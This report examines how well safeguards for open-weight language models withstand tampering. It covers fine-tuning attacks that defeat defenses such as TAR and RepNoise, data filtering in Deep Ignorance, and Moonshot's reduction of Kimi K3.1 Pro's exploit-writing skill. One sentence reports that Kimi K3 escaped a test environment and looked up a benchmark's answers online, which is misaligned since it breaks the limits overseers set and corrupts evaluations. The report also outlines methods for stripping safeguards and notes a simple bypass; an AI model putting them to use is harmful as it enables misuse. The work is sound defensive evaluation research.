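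Changing the fine-tuning data reveals the most about what the two methods do. The RepNoise model largely recovered its ability to answer harmful questions after Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it on just 100 harmless examples, although Rosati and colleagues had reported that RepNoise could withstand this kind of fine-tuning. The TAR model recovered most of its hazardous biology score after fine-tuning on text that TAR was supposed to leave alone. As with RMU, recovery after training on unrelated examples means that both models had kept much of the material that seemed to be missing.

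### Tuned settings and longer training

Qi and colleagues tested two methods. *TamperBench*, in which all 21 open-weight models failed, included five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct published by the teams that made them. Hossain and colleagues found that TAR did best of the five. Its worst score across the nine kinds of modification was 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model.

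That improvement came with a large loss of general ability. Before any tampering, the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the gap came from answers in the wrong format, but the TAR model still reached only 24% with a more lenient grader. Its lower harm score may therefore partly reflect a reduced ability to answer questions of any kind.

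Hossain and colleagues also built seven defenses and applied each to three models. None resisted the full set of modifications while preserving general ability. TAR lowered the average harm score after malicious modification from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and made no difference on the other two. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 10%, yet these models still scored at least 0.70 for harm after tampering. The team used the default settings from the defenses' original papers, so better settings might have helped.

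Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, asked what happens when an attacker trains for longer. They surveyed fifteen defenses and sorted them by how they are meant to work. Some, including TAR and RepNoise, are designed to keep the model from learning harmful behavior. Others let it learn but are designed to make its general ability collapse, leaving the attacker with a useless model. All fifteen are built around a limited attack, such as a short simulated one or one that changes the weights only slightly. Nothing enforces the protection once training moves the weights beyond what the developer prepared for.

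They tested six of the fifteen, but not TAR or RepNoise, on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each of the 24 defended models on 9,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. They measured harm and general ability at 21 points in each 3,375-step run.

The model became more harmful in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest rise was only 0.022, so this doesn't show that every defense collapsed. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, though, the six defended models ended with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. These scores aren't comparable with those in *TamperBench*, which used different questions and a different version of the scoring method.

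The results for other models varied more. The table shows four runs at the highest learning rate, with general ability measured on 600 multiple-choice questions.

| Defense and model | Harm score at the end | General ability, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | 0.069 or less | 0.425 → 0.378 |

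Vaccine failed outright, because the attacker got a model that was more harmful and more capable. VAA on Qwen3 partly worked, since the attack ruined much of the model's general ability. VAA on Zephyr was the only defense that kept harm low at all three learning rates. But the undefended Zephyr scored 0.664 on general ability, and a developer using VAA would have lost more than a third of that score before any attack.

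Zloczower and colleagues used one random seed per run and one collection of harmful examples. They also note that 3,375 steps is a limited budget, so VAA might still fail on Zephyr after more training. Defenses against fine-tuning can also fail against simpler attacks, according to *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026).

### Rules for a sound modification test

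A test should use several random seeds and report the worst result as well as the average. If fine-tuning defeats a safeguard in a hypothetical 30% of runs, a single run has a 70% chance of missing the failure, while five runs have only about a 17% chance (0.7⁵). An attacker can repeat the run as often as the budget allows and keep the most harmful model, so an average over seeds understates the risk.

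Averaging over different kinds of attack can also hide a failure. Of the 28 attacks in the first TAR paper, 20 were variations of fine-tuning on the same biology dataset. Only two used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation because it trains a small addition to the weights instead of changing all of them. The original results already showed that LoRA largely defeated TAR. If 26 attacks left a model at 28% and two raised it to 65% (again invented figures), the average would be 30.6%, and the defense would look successful.

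The tester must also tune the attack's settings, as Hossain and colleagues did with 40 trials for each model and modification. A poor choice, such as too low a learning rate, can make a weak defense look strong. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a TAR model on hazardous biology at five learning rates. At the lowest rate, the model's score was 31% after 510 steps. At the other four, it passed 60% within about 130 steps.

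Evaluators should measure harm over a range of attack budgets, because a single budget doesn't show whether the safeguard would fail at a slightly larger one. Zloczower and colleagues adopt Carlini and colleagues' advice on testing image classifiers, which includes checking that doubling the length of an attack no longer improves it. Carlini and colleagues see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 rounds but not 1,000.

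Even a budget curve can make a defense look stronger than it is. The early points in Zloczower and colleagues' curves come from runs planned to last 3,375 steps, which start with very small changes to the weights. An attacker who planned a much shorter run could probably do more damage in the same number of steps. A tester would need to tune a separate run for each budget to find the smallest one that defeats a safeguard.

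Testers also need to understand how a defense works so they can look for attacks that a standard list might omit. Qi and colleagues noticed that fine-tuning a TAR model became unstable in the first few steps, with enormous changes that seemed to damage the model. They suspected that TAR's protection depended on this instability, so they chose settings that avoided it, and the attack then worked reliably.

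Finally, the tester has to check that the tampered model still works. When Hossain and colleagues maximized harmfulness without limiting lost ability, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. The tester must also check the defended model before the attack, because otherwise a developer could score very well on tamper resistance by publishing a model that barely functions. *TamperBench*'s limit of a 10% loss doesn't cover this, since it compares each model's score after tampering with its score just before.

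Qi and colleagues compare a well-stated claim to the rating of a burglary-resistant safe. One standard rating means the safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. Buyers know the safe will open eventually, and they can decide whether 15 minutes is long enough for the police to arrive.

### A limit on slowing down training

Rosati, who led the work on RepNoise, and a partly different group of colleagues have since shown mathematically why one broad class of defenses can't stop a determined attacker. These defenses work by making fine-tuning slower. For the simplest form of training, the number of steps needed in the worst case grows like this:

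steps ≈ (L · d / ε)²

Here d is the distance between the starting weights and the weights the attacker wants, and ε is how close training has to get to its goal. L describes how sharply the loss can curve as the weights change. When the loss curves sharply, training has to take small steps to avoid overshooting, so doubling L quadruples the number of steps.

A defender can't do much about d, because a large pretrained model is usually already close to weights that suit a new task, so Rosati and colleagues targeted L. Their method, SpecDef, increases L enormously while leaving the model's answers almost unchanged. At a strong enough setting, ordinary fine-tuning broke the model instead of teaching it anything, at every learning rate they tried. Applying the method to ten layers of a model with 20 billion parameters took less than 15 seconds.

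They then proved that an attacker who understands the method can restore fast training by making the model larger. The extra computation grows in proportion to the added size, but only with the logarithm of the defender's setting. If the defender raises that setting from 1,000 to 1,000,000, the attacker's extra computation only about doubles. Under the proof's assumptions, which cover most common neural networks, the same weakness affects any defense that works by slowing training.

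The result doesn't rule out durable safeguards that work by some means other than slowing down training. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data may be one. But no defense can make misuse more expensive than training a new model without safeguards, which an attacker with enough money can do.

### Whether raising the cost is worth it

Defenders reply that a safeguard can be useful without being unbreakable. Many people who weaken a model's safeguards do so by accident, and they won't search for the settings that defeat a defense. Rosati and colleagues therefore distinguish accidental misuse, where slowing harmful training helps, from determined attacks, where it offers only limited security. Qi and colleagues agree that protection against harmless fine-tuning would be progress, as long as developers make clear that they claim nothing more.

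Some evidence supports this more modest benefit. In *TamperBench*, a defense called CRL reduced the average harm score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but it did not change the average after malicious fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues also tried a weakened attack with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples. After they tuned the settings of a defense called Booster, Qwen3-8B's score under this attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, every version they tried scored at least 0.82.

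Tamirisa and colleagues also argue that developers have a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and may be liable for the results if anyone can easily turn their models to harmful uses. A defense that stops careless users could help show that a developer took care, even if an expert could get past it.

So far, these defenses have added little to a deliberate attacker's costs. In the 2026 tests by Rosati and colleagues, an undefended Llama model needed 10 to 30 fine-tuning steps to pass 60% on hazardous biology at the four higher learning rates. The TAR model needed 66 to 126, roughly three to seven times as many. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on a fairly small model cost about $200, or 2 cents a step. At that price, 126 steps would cost about $2.50, and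 the 5,000 steps in TAR's original claim would cost about $100.

Each step takes more compute on a larger model, but the forum post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps changes with size. Hossain and colleagues tried one kind of malicious fine-tuning on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which then reached a harm score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. This shows that larger models are also easy to alter, but neither model had a special defense, so it doesn't show how well TAR or RepNoise would protect a larger model.

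## Deep Ignorance: filtering the training data and then attacking the result

TAR and RepNoise try to suppress knowledge that a model already has. Data filtering removes the text the model would have learned it from before training begins. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), published in August 2025 by the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, was then the largest open test of this idea. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, then tried to teach the filtered models what the filtering had removed.

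### A blocklist, then a classifier

The researchers wanted to remove from the training data biology that could help someone make a weapon, and they used the WMDP biology questions as a stand-in for it. They built a two-stage filter using the 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects that come with WMDP.

The first stage is a blocklist. The researchers used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to search 15,231 of the papers for technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. They discarded terms that were also common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. A document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training data. This is a plain text search, so it took little compute to run on more than 400 million documents. About 92% of them passed.

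The second stage was a classifier, a small model trained on 198,184 labeled documents to tell hazardous biology from other text. It gave each document the blocklist had flagged a hazard score from 0 to 1. The researchers set the limit at 0.0105, so a flagged document got through only if the classifier was almost sure it was harmless.

The blocklist alone caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a test set that included web pages, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The share of flagged documents that were harmless was probably much higher in the real training data. With the classifier's limit raised to 0.5, the blocklist and classifier together removed 0.94% of the documents from the main stage of training, compared with 8.42% for the blocklist alone.

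The study mainly compares two filters. The "strong" filter skips the classifier and removes every flagged document, which came to 8.42% in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage with more scientific text. The "weak" filter works the same way in the main stage but uses the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96%. Even with the classifier in both stages, filtering added only 0.83% to the computation needed to train a model.

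### Models that differ only in their training data

The unfiltered model is a matched build for all the filtered ones, with the same architecture, training settings, and amount of training text (550 billion tokens). EleutherAI's blog post about the study, *Deep Ignorance*, explains that this matching allows causal claims about filtering. The researchers also ran the bare weights, which rules out the application layer as a cause.

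Unlearning studies can also compare a model with and without the treatment, but the treated model once had the knowledge and may still contain it even if its outputs don't show it. All the models in this study started from random weights, so a filtered model could learn only from the remaining text. A low score is therefore much better evidence that the knowledge is missing.

The filtered models read other text in place of what the filter removed, including some documents a second time, so the comparison measures the combined effect of removal and replacement. Each filter setting also has only one trained model, and a second run with a different random start might have scored a little differently. But four combinations of the two filters all gave similar results on hazardous biology, so a lucky run probably doesn't explain the effect.

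One training run took about 15,600 GPU hours, or five days on 128 processors, and the computing contract for all the project's main training runs cost $476,000. The researchers published 18 models, so others can at least repeat the tests without repeating the training.

### What the filtered models knew

WMDP is flawed because a model can often guess the right answer from the options alone. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues showed three other models only the options, and the models scored between 50% and 55%, about twice what random guessing would give.

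The researchers therefore removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly in this way, leaving 868. They also ran a stricter version, called cloze, which does not show the model the options together. The model rates how likely each answer is as a continuation of the question, and the highest-rated answer counts as its choice. Random guessing scores about 25% on both versions.

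| Training data | Hazardous biology, guessable questions removed | Hazardous biology, cloze | MMLU (general knowledge) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The strong filter reduced the model to chance accuracy on the cloze version, but both filtered models kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance on the multiple-choice version. General biology knowledge may help with some of the multiple-choice questions, and the remaining options may still contain clues.

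The filtered models might also have scored lower because they had seen fewer exam questions about biology. To check this, the researchers gave the unfiltered and weakly filtered models extra training on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the blocklist flagged. Both improved by about 2 points, and the gap between them remained.

General ability hardly changed, although the strong filter removed about one document in twelve. But the unfiltered model answered the hazardous questions only moderately well. The researchers had stopped adding training once their models reached about 50% on the full WMDP biology test, so the study can't show how much filtering would take away from a model with far more knowledge.

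### Fine-tuning for 10,000 steps

For the modification test, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the WMDP papers, the source of the exam questions. Each run went through the papers twice, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They ran the attack four times per model, twice changing all the weights and twice using LoRA.

All the models got better at hazardous biology, but after the attack the filtered ones still scored lower than the unfiltered model had before it. For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking, which Che and colleagues tested under the name representation rerouting, to the unfiltered model. A small amount of fine-tuning returned its score to the level it had before circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text also undid circuit breaking, but it didn't raise the filtered models' scores.

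This study defines "resistant" fairly generously. EleutherAI counts a filtered model as resistant if its score stays below the unfiltered model's, so a model that had regained most of the missing knowledge would still pass. The plots also show the average of the four attacks rather than the strongest one.

The paper includes a table of the largest fine-tuning budgets in earlier tests on hazardous biology. The version below leaves out five of those tests and adds a column showing the number of steps multiplied by the batch size (the number of examples in each step).

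| Study | Different examples | Batch size | Steps | Steps × batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 4 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

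The new test runs for ten times as many steps as the one by Qi and colleagues but processes only two and a half times as many examples. The table lists 500 steps for Tamirisa and colleagues, although they claimed resistance to 5,000 in the first version of their paper. The budgets also show how far each group tested, and most of the defenses had failed well before that point. The advantage of filtering is therefore clearer from the direct comparison with circuit breaking than from the table.

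Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of these fine-tuning runs costs about $50. They treat this as the cost of undoing the filter, but it slightly underestimates that cost because the filtered models had not fully caught up when the runs ended.

O'Brien and colleagues expect an attacker to have more trouble finding good data than paying for computing, and note that the WMDP papers and questions together cost more than $200,000 to produce. Much of that money presumably went to experts who wrote the questions, which an attacker doesn't need. The papers came from PubMed, a public database. Truly dangerous material may be much harder to find, but their study couldn't test that.

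### Information in the prompt

The researchers tested how well a filtered model uses information supplied in its prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the hazardous papers. Without the abstract, a filtered model scored close to chance. With the abstract in the prompt, it did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. A search tool that found the right paper would have much the same effect.

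O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone with such a search tool could read the paper without the model. That limits the harm, but a beginner may not understand the paper, and language models are good at explaining difficult text.

Circuit breaking helped with this problem because it disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text, wherever the text comes from. Models with both defenses failed the questions even when the prompt included the abstract. They were also more resistant than models with filtering alone when the prompt contained 16 sample questions with answers, or when the attacker altered the model's activations while it ran. Circuit breaking added little or no protection against fine-tuning.

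None of the models, even those with both defenses, withstood being fine-tuned and then asked questions with the abstract in the prompt. This is probably because fine-tuning removes the circuit breaking, and the filter doesn't protect against text in the prompt.

The researchers also tried using invented documents to teach the models false biology in the final stage of training. They expected this to strengthen the filter, but it often raised the hazardous-biology scores. They suspect the documents made the models more familiar with the subject and so better at guessing.

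### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering seems much less effective against bad behavior than against specific facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from another group, one of them trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into answering harmful requests, and it was much easier to mislead with examples in the prompt.

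Their explanation is that precise scientific facts appear in a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most of the text a model would learn them from. Agreeing to a harmful request or writing an insult takes no special knowledge, and a model can learn to do either from almost any text. This is still a hypothesis, and the test behind it used small models.

A developer can also filter facts out of the training data and then train the model to refuse questions about them. Rathi and Radford (2026) tried this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. When they removed whole documents, the model after refusal training refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. When they removed only the medical words and phrases within documents, the model refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered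 model with the same refusal training, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests.

### Filters that fell short

Anthropic ran a similar study at about the same time, using pairs of models trained with and without text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that the best filter lowered the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. That removes a third of the model's lead over random guessing, a much weaker effect than on the cloze test in *Deep Ignorance*. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the effect survives fine-tuning.

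Chen and colleagues also tried adding a second check by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate classifier in their tests. The model trained on that data scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than the unfiltered model. They had tested the classifiers on documents written by language models, and they suspect that real training data looked too different from those documents. A developer who reports only its filter's accuracy has therefore not shown that filtering reduced the model's knowledge.

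Casper and colleagues cite a finding that one form of filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. They say that results seem to depend on the details of the filter, and that developers often leave these details, including how much data they removed, out of their model documentation.

Filtering also works less well when text is mislabeled or unlabeled. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) labeled only half of their training data and let the rest through. The filtered models could then predict text on the unwanted subjects about as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering is also harder because internet text is in many languages and because whether a document is harmful depends on its context. *Deep Ignorance* avoided the language problem because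 its main dataset was in English.

### Other subjects and larger models

In all the 2026 studies, filtering removed more knowledge from larger models. Most of the studies measure knowledge by loss, a score for how badly a model predicts a text, because very small models do little better than chance on exams.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and asked how much training an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed about 1/30 of the filtered model's computing power to match it when whole documents had been removed, and about 1/7,000 when individual words and phrases had been removed.

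Roland and colleagues found the same trend up to 5 billion parameters. Their filtered models kept their knowledge of virology and lost their knowledge of cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code, so the pattern isn't limited to biology or medicine. They think a small model improves on any subject mostly by learning how language works in general, which filtering doesn't affect, while a larger model has room to learn more facts about the subject and so loses more when they are filtered out. They trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion parameters and above.

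Maiwald and colleagues tested models that predict protein sequences instead of words. They found that removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, and that this effect grew with model size, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Predictions about other proteins changed little.

The models in *Deep Ignorance* are tiny by commercial standards. GLM-5.3 has more than a hundred times as many parameters, so evidence about filtering at that size has to come from developers, as it does for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

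### How quickly filtered knowledge returns

The follow-up studies are less encouraging about fine-tuning. In the protein models, fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost performance and cost under $80 even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become an obstacle for much larger models.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found that filtering was even easier to undo for medical text. A filtered model with about 1 billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. In *Deep Ignorance*, 305 million tokens were not enough to close the gap.

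The two studies measured different things, which probably explains much of this. A model can quickly get better at predicting medical papers by learning how they are written. To answer exam questions, it needs particular facts, and it has to come across each of them. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also trained on far more text, so the unfiltered one was harder to match. The 10,000-step figure comes from one set of models on one exam, and a developer can't apply it to a different model or subject.

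Filtering's lead over unlearning varies just as much. On medical text, Rathi and Radford's largest document-filtered model took 1.5 times as much fine-tuning to catch up as a model treated with RMU. The model trained with their more precise filter, which removes words and phrases, took 13 times as much as the RMU model.

Glarou and Jaggi got a larger improvement by using some of the removed documents. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. Their largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and its predictions of general text were nearly unaffected. At 113 million parameters, the improvement was only threefold. Even 2.09 million tokens is less than 1% of the fine-tuning data in *Deep Ignorance*.

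Other researchers keep the dangerous text in the training data but confine what the model learns from it to a part they can remove. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model treated this way took as many fine-tuning steps to relearn the subject as one trained on strictly filtered data. Roland and colleagues add a small separate module for each sensitive subject and direct most of the learning on that subject into it. Deleting the module gives roughly the same result as filtering, and the remaining model held up about as well as a filtered one when fine-tuned on 0.5 million tokens.

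A developer could delete such modules before publishing the weights. It could also run the model with and without a module, which would give an approximate matched build from a single training run.

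## Kimi K3.1 Pro: a developer's published comparison with and without the fix

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 6.9 billion for the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Before publishing the weights in November 2026, Moonshot removed material on hacking from the later stages of training. It also reported how well the model could write exploits with and without this removal, a comparison developers rarely publish.

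### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot AI's October 2026 launch post, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with far more post-training. Much of this was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. As the training increased, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to the summary of the post in Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

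Moonshot had not intended to teach the model to hack. The company traced the skill to security content in the mid-training data, which is used between main training and post-training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes Moonshot's aim "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot didn't want to remove the model's hacking ability completely. Like Z.ai, it argues that open weights help defenders, for example by letting organizations check old software that rarely gets a security review. So the released model's 81% score on an exploit test isn't necessarily a failure by Moonshot's standard.

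### The exploit test

Moonshot used an internal test called xdev-bench-hard. Its tasks reproduce real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the Exim mail server and Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. According to Antipov (2026), in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*, the model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It must then write an exploit that runs code of its choice in an isolated environment, and retrieve a hidden string to prove that the exploit worked. A task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, and there is no strict limit on time or output length.

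Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives Moonshot's scores for four models.

| Model | Solved | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 14.3% |

Antipov warns that 81% doesn't mean the model could break into eight of any ten programs. An attacker looking for an unknown flaw has no hint, and often no source code.

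### A sixth of the gain, or twice as many failures

Without the filter, the new training would have raised the score from 33.3% to 90.5%, a gain of 57.2 points. With the filter, the score rose to 81.0%, a gain of 47.7 points. The filter therefore reduced the gain by about a sixth and doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19.0%.

Both descriptions are correct because they divide the same 9.5 points by different numbers. The first divides them by the model's total gain over K3, which makes the filter's effect look small. The second divides them by the small share of tasks that the unfiltered build failed, which makes the effect look large, as it would for almost any drop from a score above 90%.

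Which one is more useful depends on what an attacker needs. Suppose each build's test score is its chance of exploiting any given flaw, independently of the others. The filter then makes almost no difference to an attacker who has two flaws to choose from and needs only one exploit, who would succeed 99% of the time with the unfiltered build and 96% with the released model. But if an attack needs five exploits in a row, the filter lowers the chance of success from 61% to 35%. Real attackers can usually try again or look for another way in, so the first case is probably more common.

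The fraction "a sixth" also depends on counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, 90.5% within three attempts would correspond to about 54% per attempt, the released model's score to 43%, and K3's to 13%. The filter would then have removed about 12 of the 42 points gained, or 28%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so these aren't estimates of the true rates. But a score that credits the best of several attempts can understate a filter's effect, especially near 100%.

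### How many tasks the percentages stand for

If each score is the share of tasks solved, all four scores fit a test of 21 tasks, with K3 solving 7, the unfiltered build 19, the released model 17 and DeepSeek's model 18. The only other totals below 100 that fit are 42, 63 and 84.

With 21 tasks, the filter's whole effect would be a difference of two tasks. If the two runs were independent samples, the standard error of that difference would be about 10.7 points, which is larger than the difference. Even with 84 tasks, the difference would be only about 1.8 standard errors.

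Both builds attempted the same tasks, which can make a comparison more precise but wouldn't help much here. In the best case for Moonshot, the released model failed two tasks that the unfiltered build solved, and solved none that the unfiltered build failed. Even if the filter had no effect, two tasks on which the builds differed would both favor the unfiltered build one time in four.

Antipov attributes the 9.5-point difference to a deliberate intervention. That is plausible, since a model trained on fewer security tasks should be worse at them, but 21 tasks are too few to establish it. The improvement over K3 is much clearer, because a rise from 7 tasks to 17 would be about 3.6 standard errors.

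Moonshot could settle the matter by publishing the number of tasks and the result of every attempt. It could also run more tasks, since with about 106, a 9.5-point difference would equal two standard errors.

### What the comparison can show

The test is well designed, though its size may be a weakness. Antipov reports that Moonshot trained both builds by the same scheme and that only the second went through the extra filtering. The unfiltered build is therefore a matched comparison, which outsiders didn't have for GLM-5.3. K3 is a poorer comparison because K3.1 Pro had far more training and a changed architecture. 问舟 (2026) reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that Moonshot replaced some of the layers that relate each token to the rest of the text with ones that need less computation.

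If the difference is real and Moonshot ran both builds with no application layer, it comes from the weights. That would also be true if the same filter was active in both runs, since the builds would still differ only in their weights. But the filter could change the size of the difference by blocking some tasks for both builds.

Missing skill may not explain the whole difference. AsiaOne describes the unfiltered build as a similar version without the "risk-reduction measures". If those measures included extra refusal training, the released model may have refused a task or two that it could have done. That isn't very likely on this kind of exercise, because NIST found in July that K3's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits. Moonshot could check by counting refusals among the failed attempts.

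The unfiltered build may also have had an advantage that wouldn't carry over to new flaws. According to Maier, the test uses recently disclosed vulnerabilities, and security researchers often publish detailed accounts of such flaws. If the data that Moonshot removed included some of these accounts, the unfiltered build could have memorized part of the answer. If the builds had internet access during the test, they could also have looked up answers. Constantin reports that K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment and finding a benchmark's answers online.

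Moonshot also says that the filter left the model's other abilities intact. The released model scores well on ordinary programming, with 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. But the unfiltered build's score on the same test is needed to show that the filter didn't lower the result. If that build also scored several points higher there, the drop on exploits might partly reflect a weaker model overall.

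### Why most of the skill remained

Moonshot's explanation is that a model gets better at hacking, even without security training, as it gets better at programming, finding bugs and carrying out long tasks. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis about their own results, that filtering works best on precise facts found in few documents. Writing an exploit requires some specialized facts, but also the ability to read unfamiliar code and keep trying until something works, which a model can learn from any large programming project.

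An incomplete filter would produce the same result. Maier notes that the launch post gives no information about the training data, so readers can't tell how much Moonshot removed or how it decided what counted as security material. Code that fixes a security flaw, for instance, is ordinary programming that also shows how the flaw worked.

K3.1 Pro started from K3's weights, which already held whatever K3 had learned about security, whereas the models in *Deep Ignorance* started from random weights. Filtering the later training stages could limit what K3.1 Pro learned next, but it couldn't remove what the model had already learned. "Capability removal" is therefore too strong a term, because Moonshot only made a large increase in capability somewhat smaller.

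### Could someone restore the missing part?

Antipov points out that nobody knows how hard it would be to restore the ability that Moonshot reduced. The launch post reports no modification test, so it doesn't support a claim that the effect would survive even a low-budget attempt to reverse it.

K3's unfiltered weights were already public, as the newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reported. Someone could add security training to K3 and avoid the filter. But K3 solved only a third of the tasks, and Moonshot needed a lot of computing power to raise that to 90.5%. K3.1 Pro is a much better starting point because it already has most of the skill.

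The model's size is an obstacle. 问舟 puts the weights at about 5.6 terabytes with 16 bits per parameter and 1.4 terabytes when compressed to 4 bits. Either is far too large for a home computer, though a professional team could handle it. The budgets reported in experiments on restoring filtered knowledge in small models vary too much to predict the budget needed here.

Recovering everything the filter took away would also raise the score only from 81.0% to 90.5%, which many attackers wouldn't find worth the expense. The small gap makes a modification test difficult as well, because full recovery would mean solving only two more of the 21 tasks, and the unmodified model could do that by luck on a second run.

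### Staying behind the frontier

Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Maier calls the argument serious but notes that outsiders can't check it, because it depends on the same internal test. In independent tests by UK and US institutes, the predecessor, K3, scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3.1 Pro is so much stronger than K3 on Moonshot's test that K3's score is weak evidence of how K3.1 Pro compares with closed models.

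The aim sets no fixed limit on what an open-weight model may do. As closed models improve, a developer can publish weights that are more dangerous each year and still meet it. Moonshot defends this by arguing that dangerous abilities should spread gradually, so that defenders have time to use the stronger closed models first.

But filters and account rules may keep an attacker from using those closed models for hacking, so a downloaded model that is three months behind could still be the most capable one the attacker can freely use. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from Thinking Machines, another open-weight developer, treats a finding that a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous capability as important but not sufficient.

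Other open models are a better baseline for that attacker. In Moonshot's figures, DeepSeek's open model was slightly better at exploits than the released K3.1 Pro and slightly worse than the unfiltered build. The filter may therefore have kept Moonshot from publishing the strongest of these models, but if the test has 21 tasks, each gap is a single task.

### After the weights came out

Moonshot AI's launch post said the weights would be released by November 4. 问舟 reported their release on the morning of November 5 in Beijing, when it was still November 4 in the United States. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed it later that day.

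Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, labels the file as 8-bit. The 81.0% figure dates from the launch in October and applies to the published file only if Moonshot tested the same version. A difference in precision might not affect exploit writing, but one brought back refusals in the 70-billion-parameter R1 1776.

Five days after the release, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) published *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* for the research organization FAR.AI. They reported that direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time, but that a simple bypass raised the success rate to as much as 99.4%.

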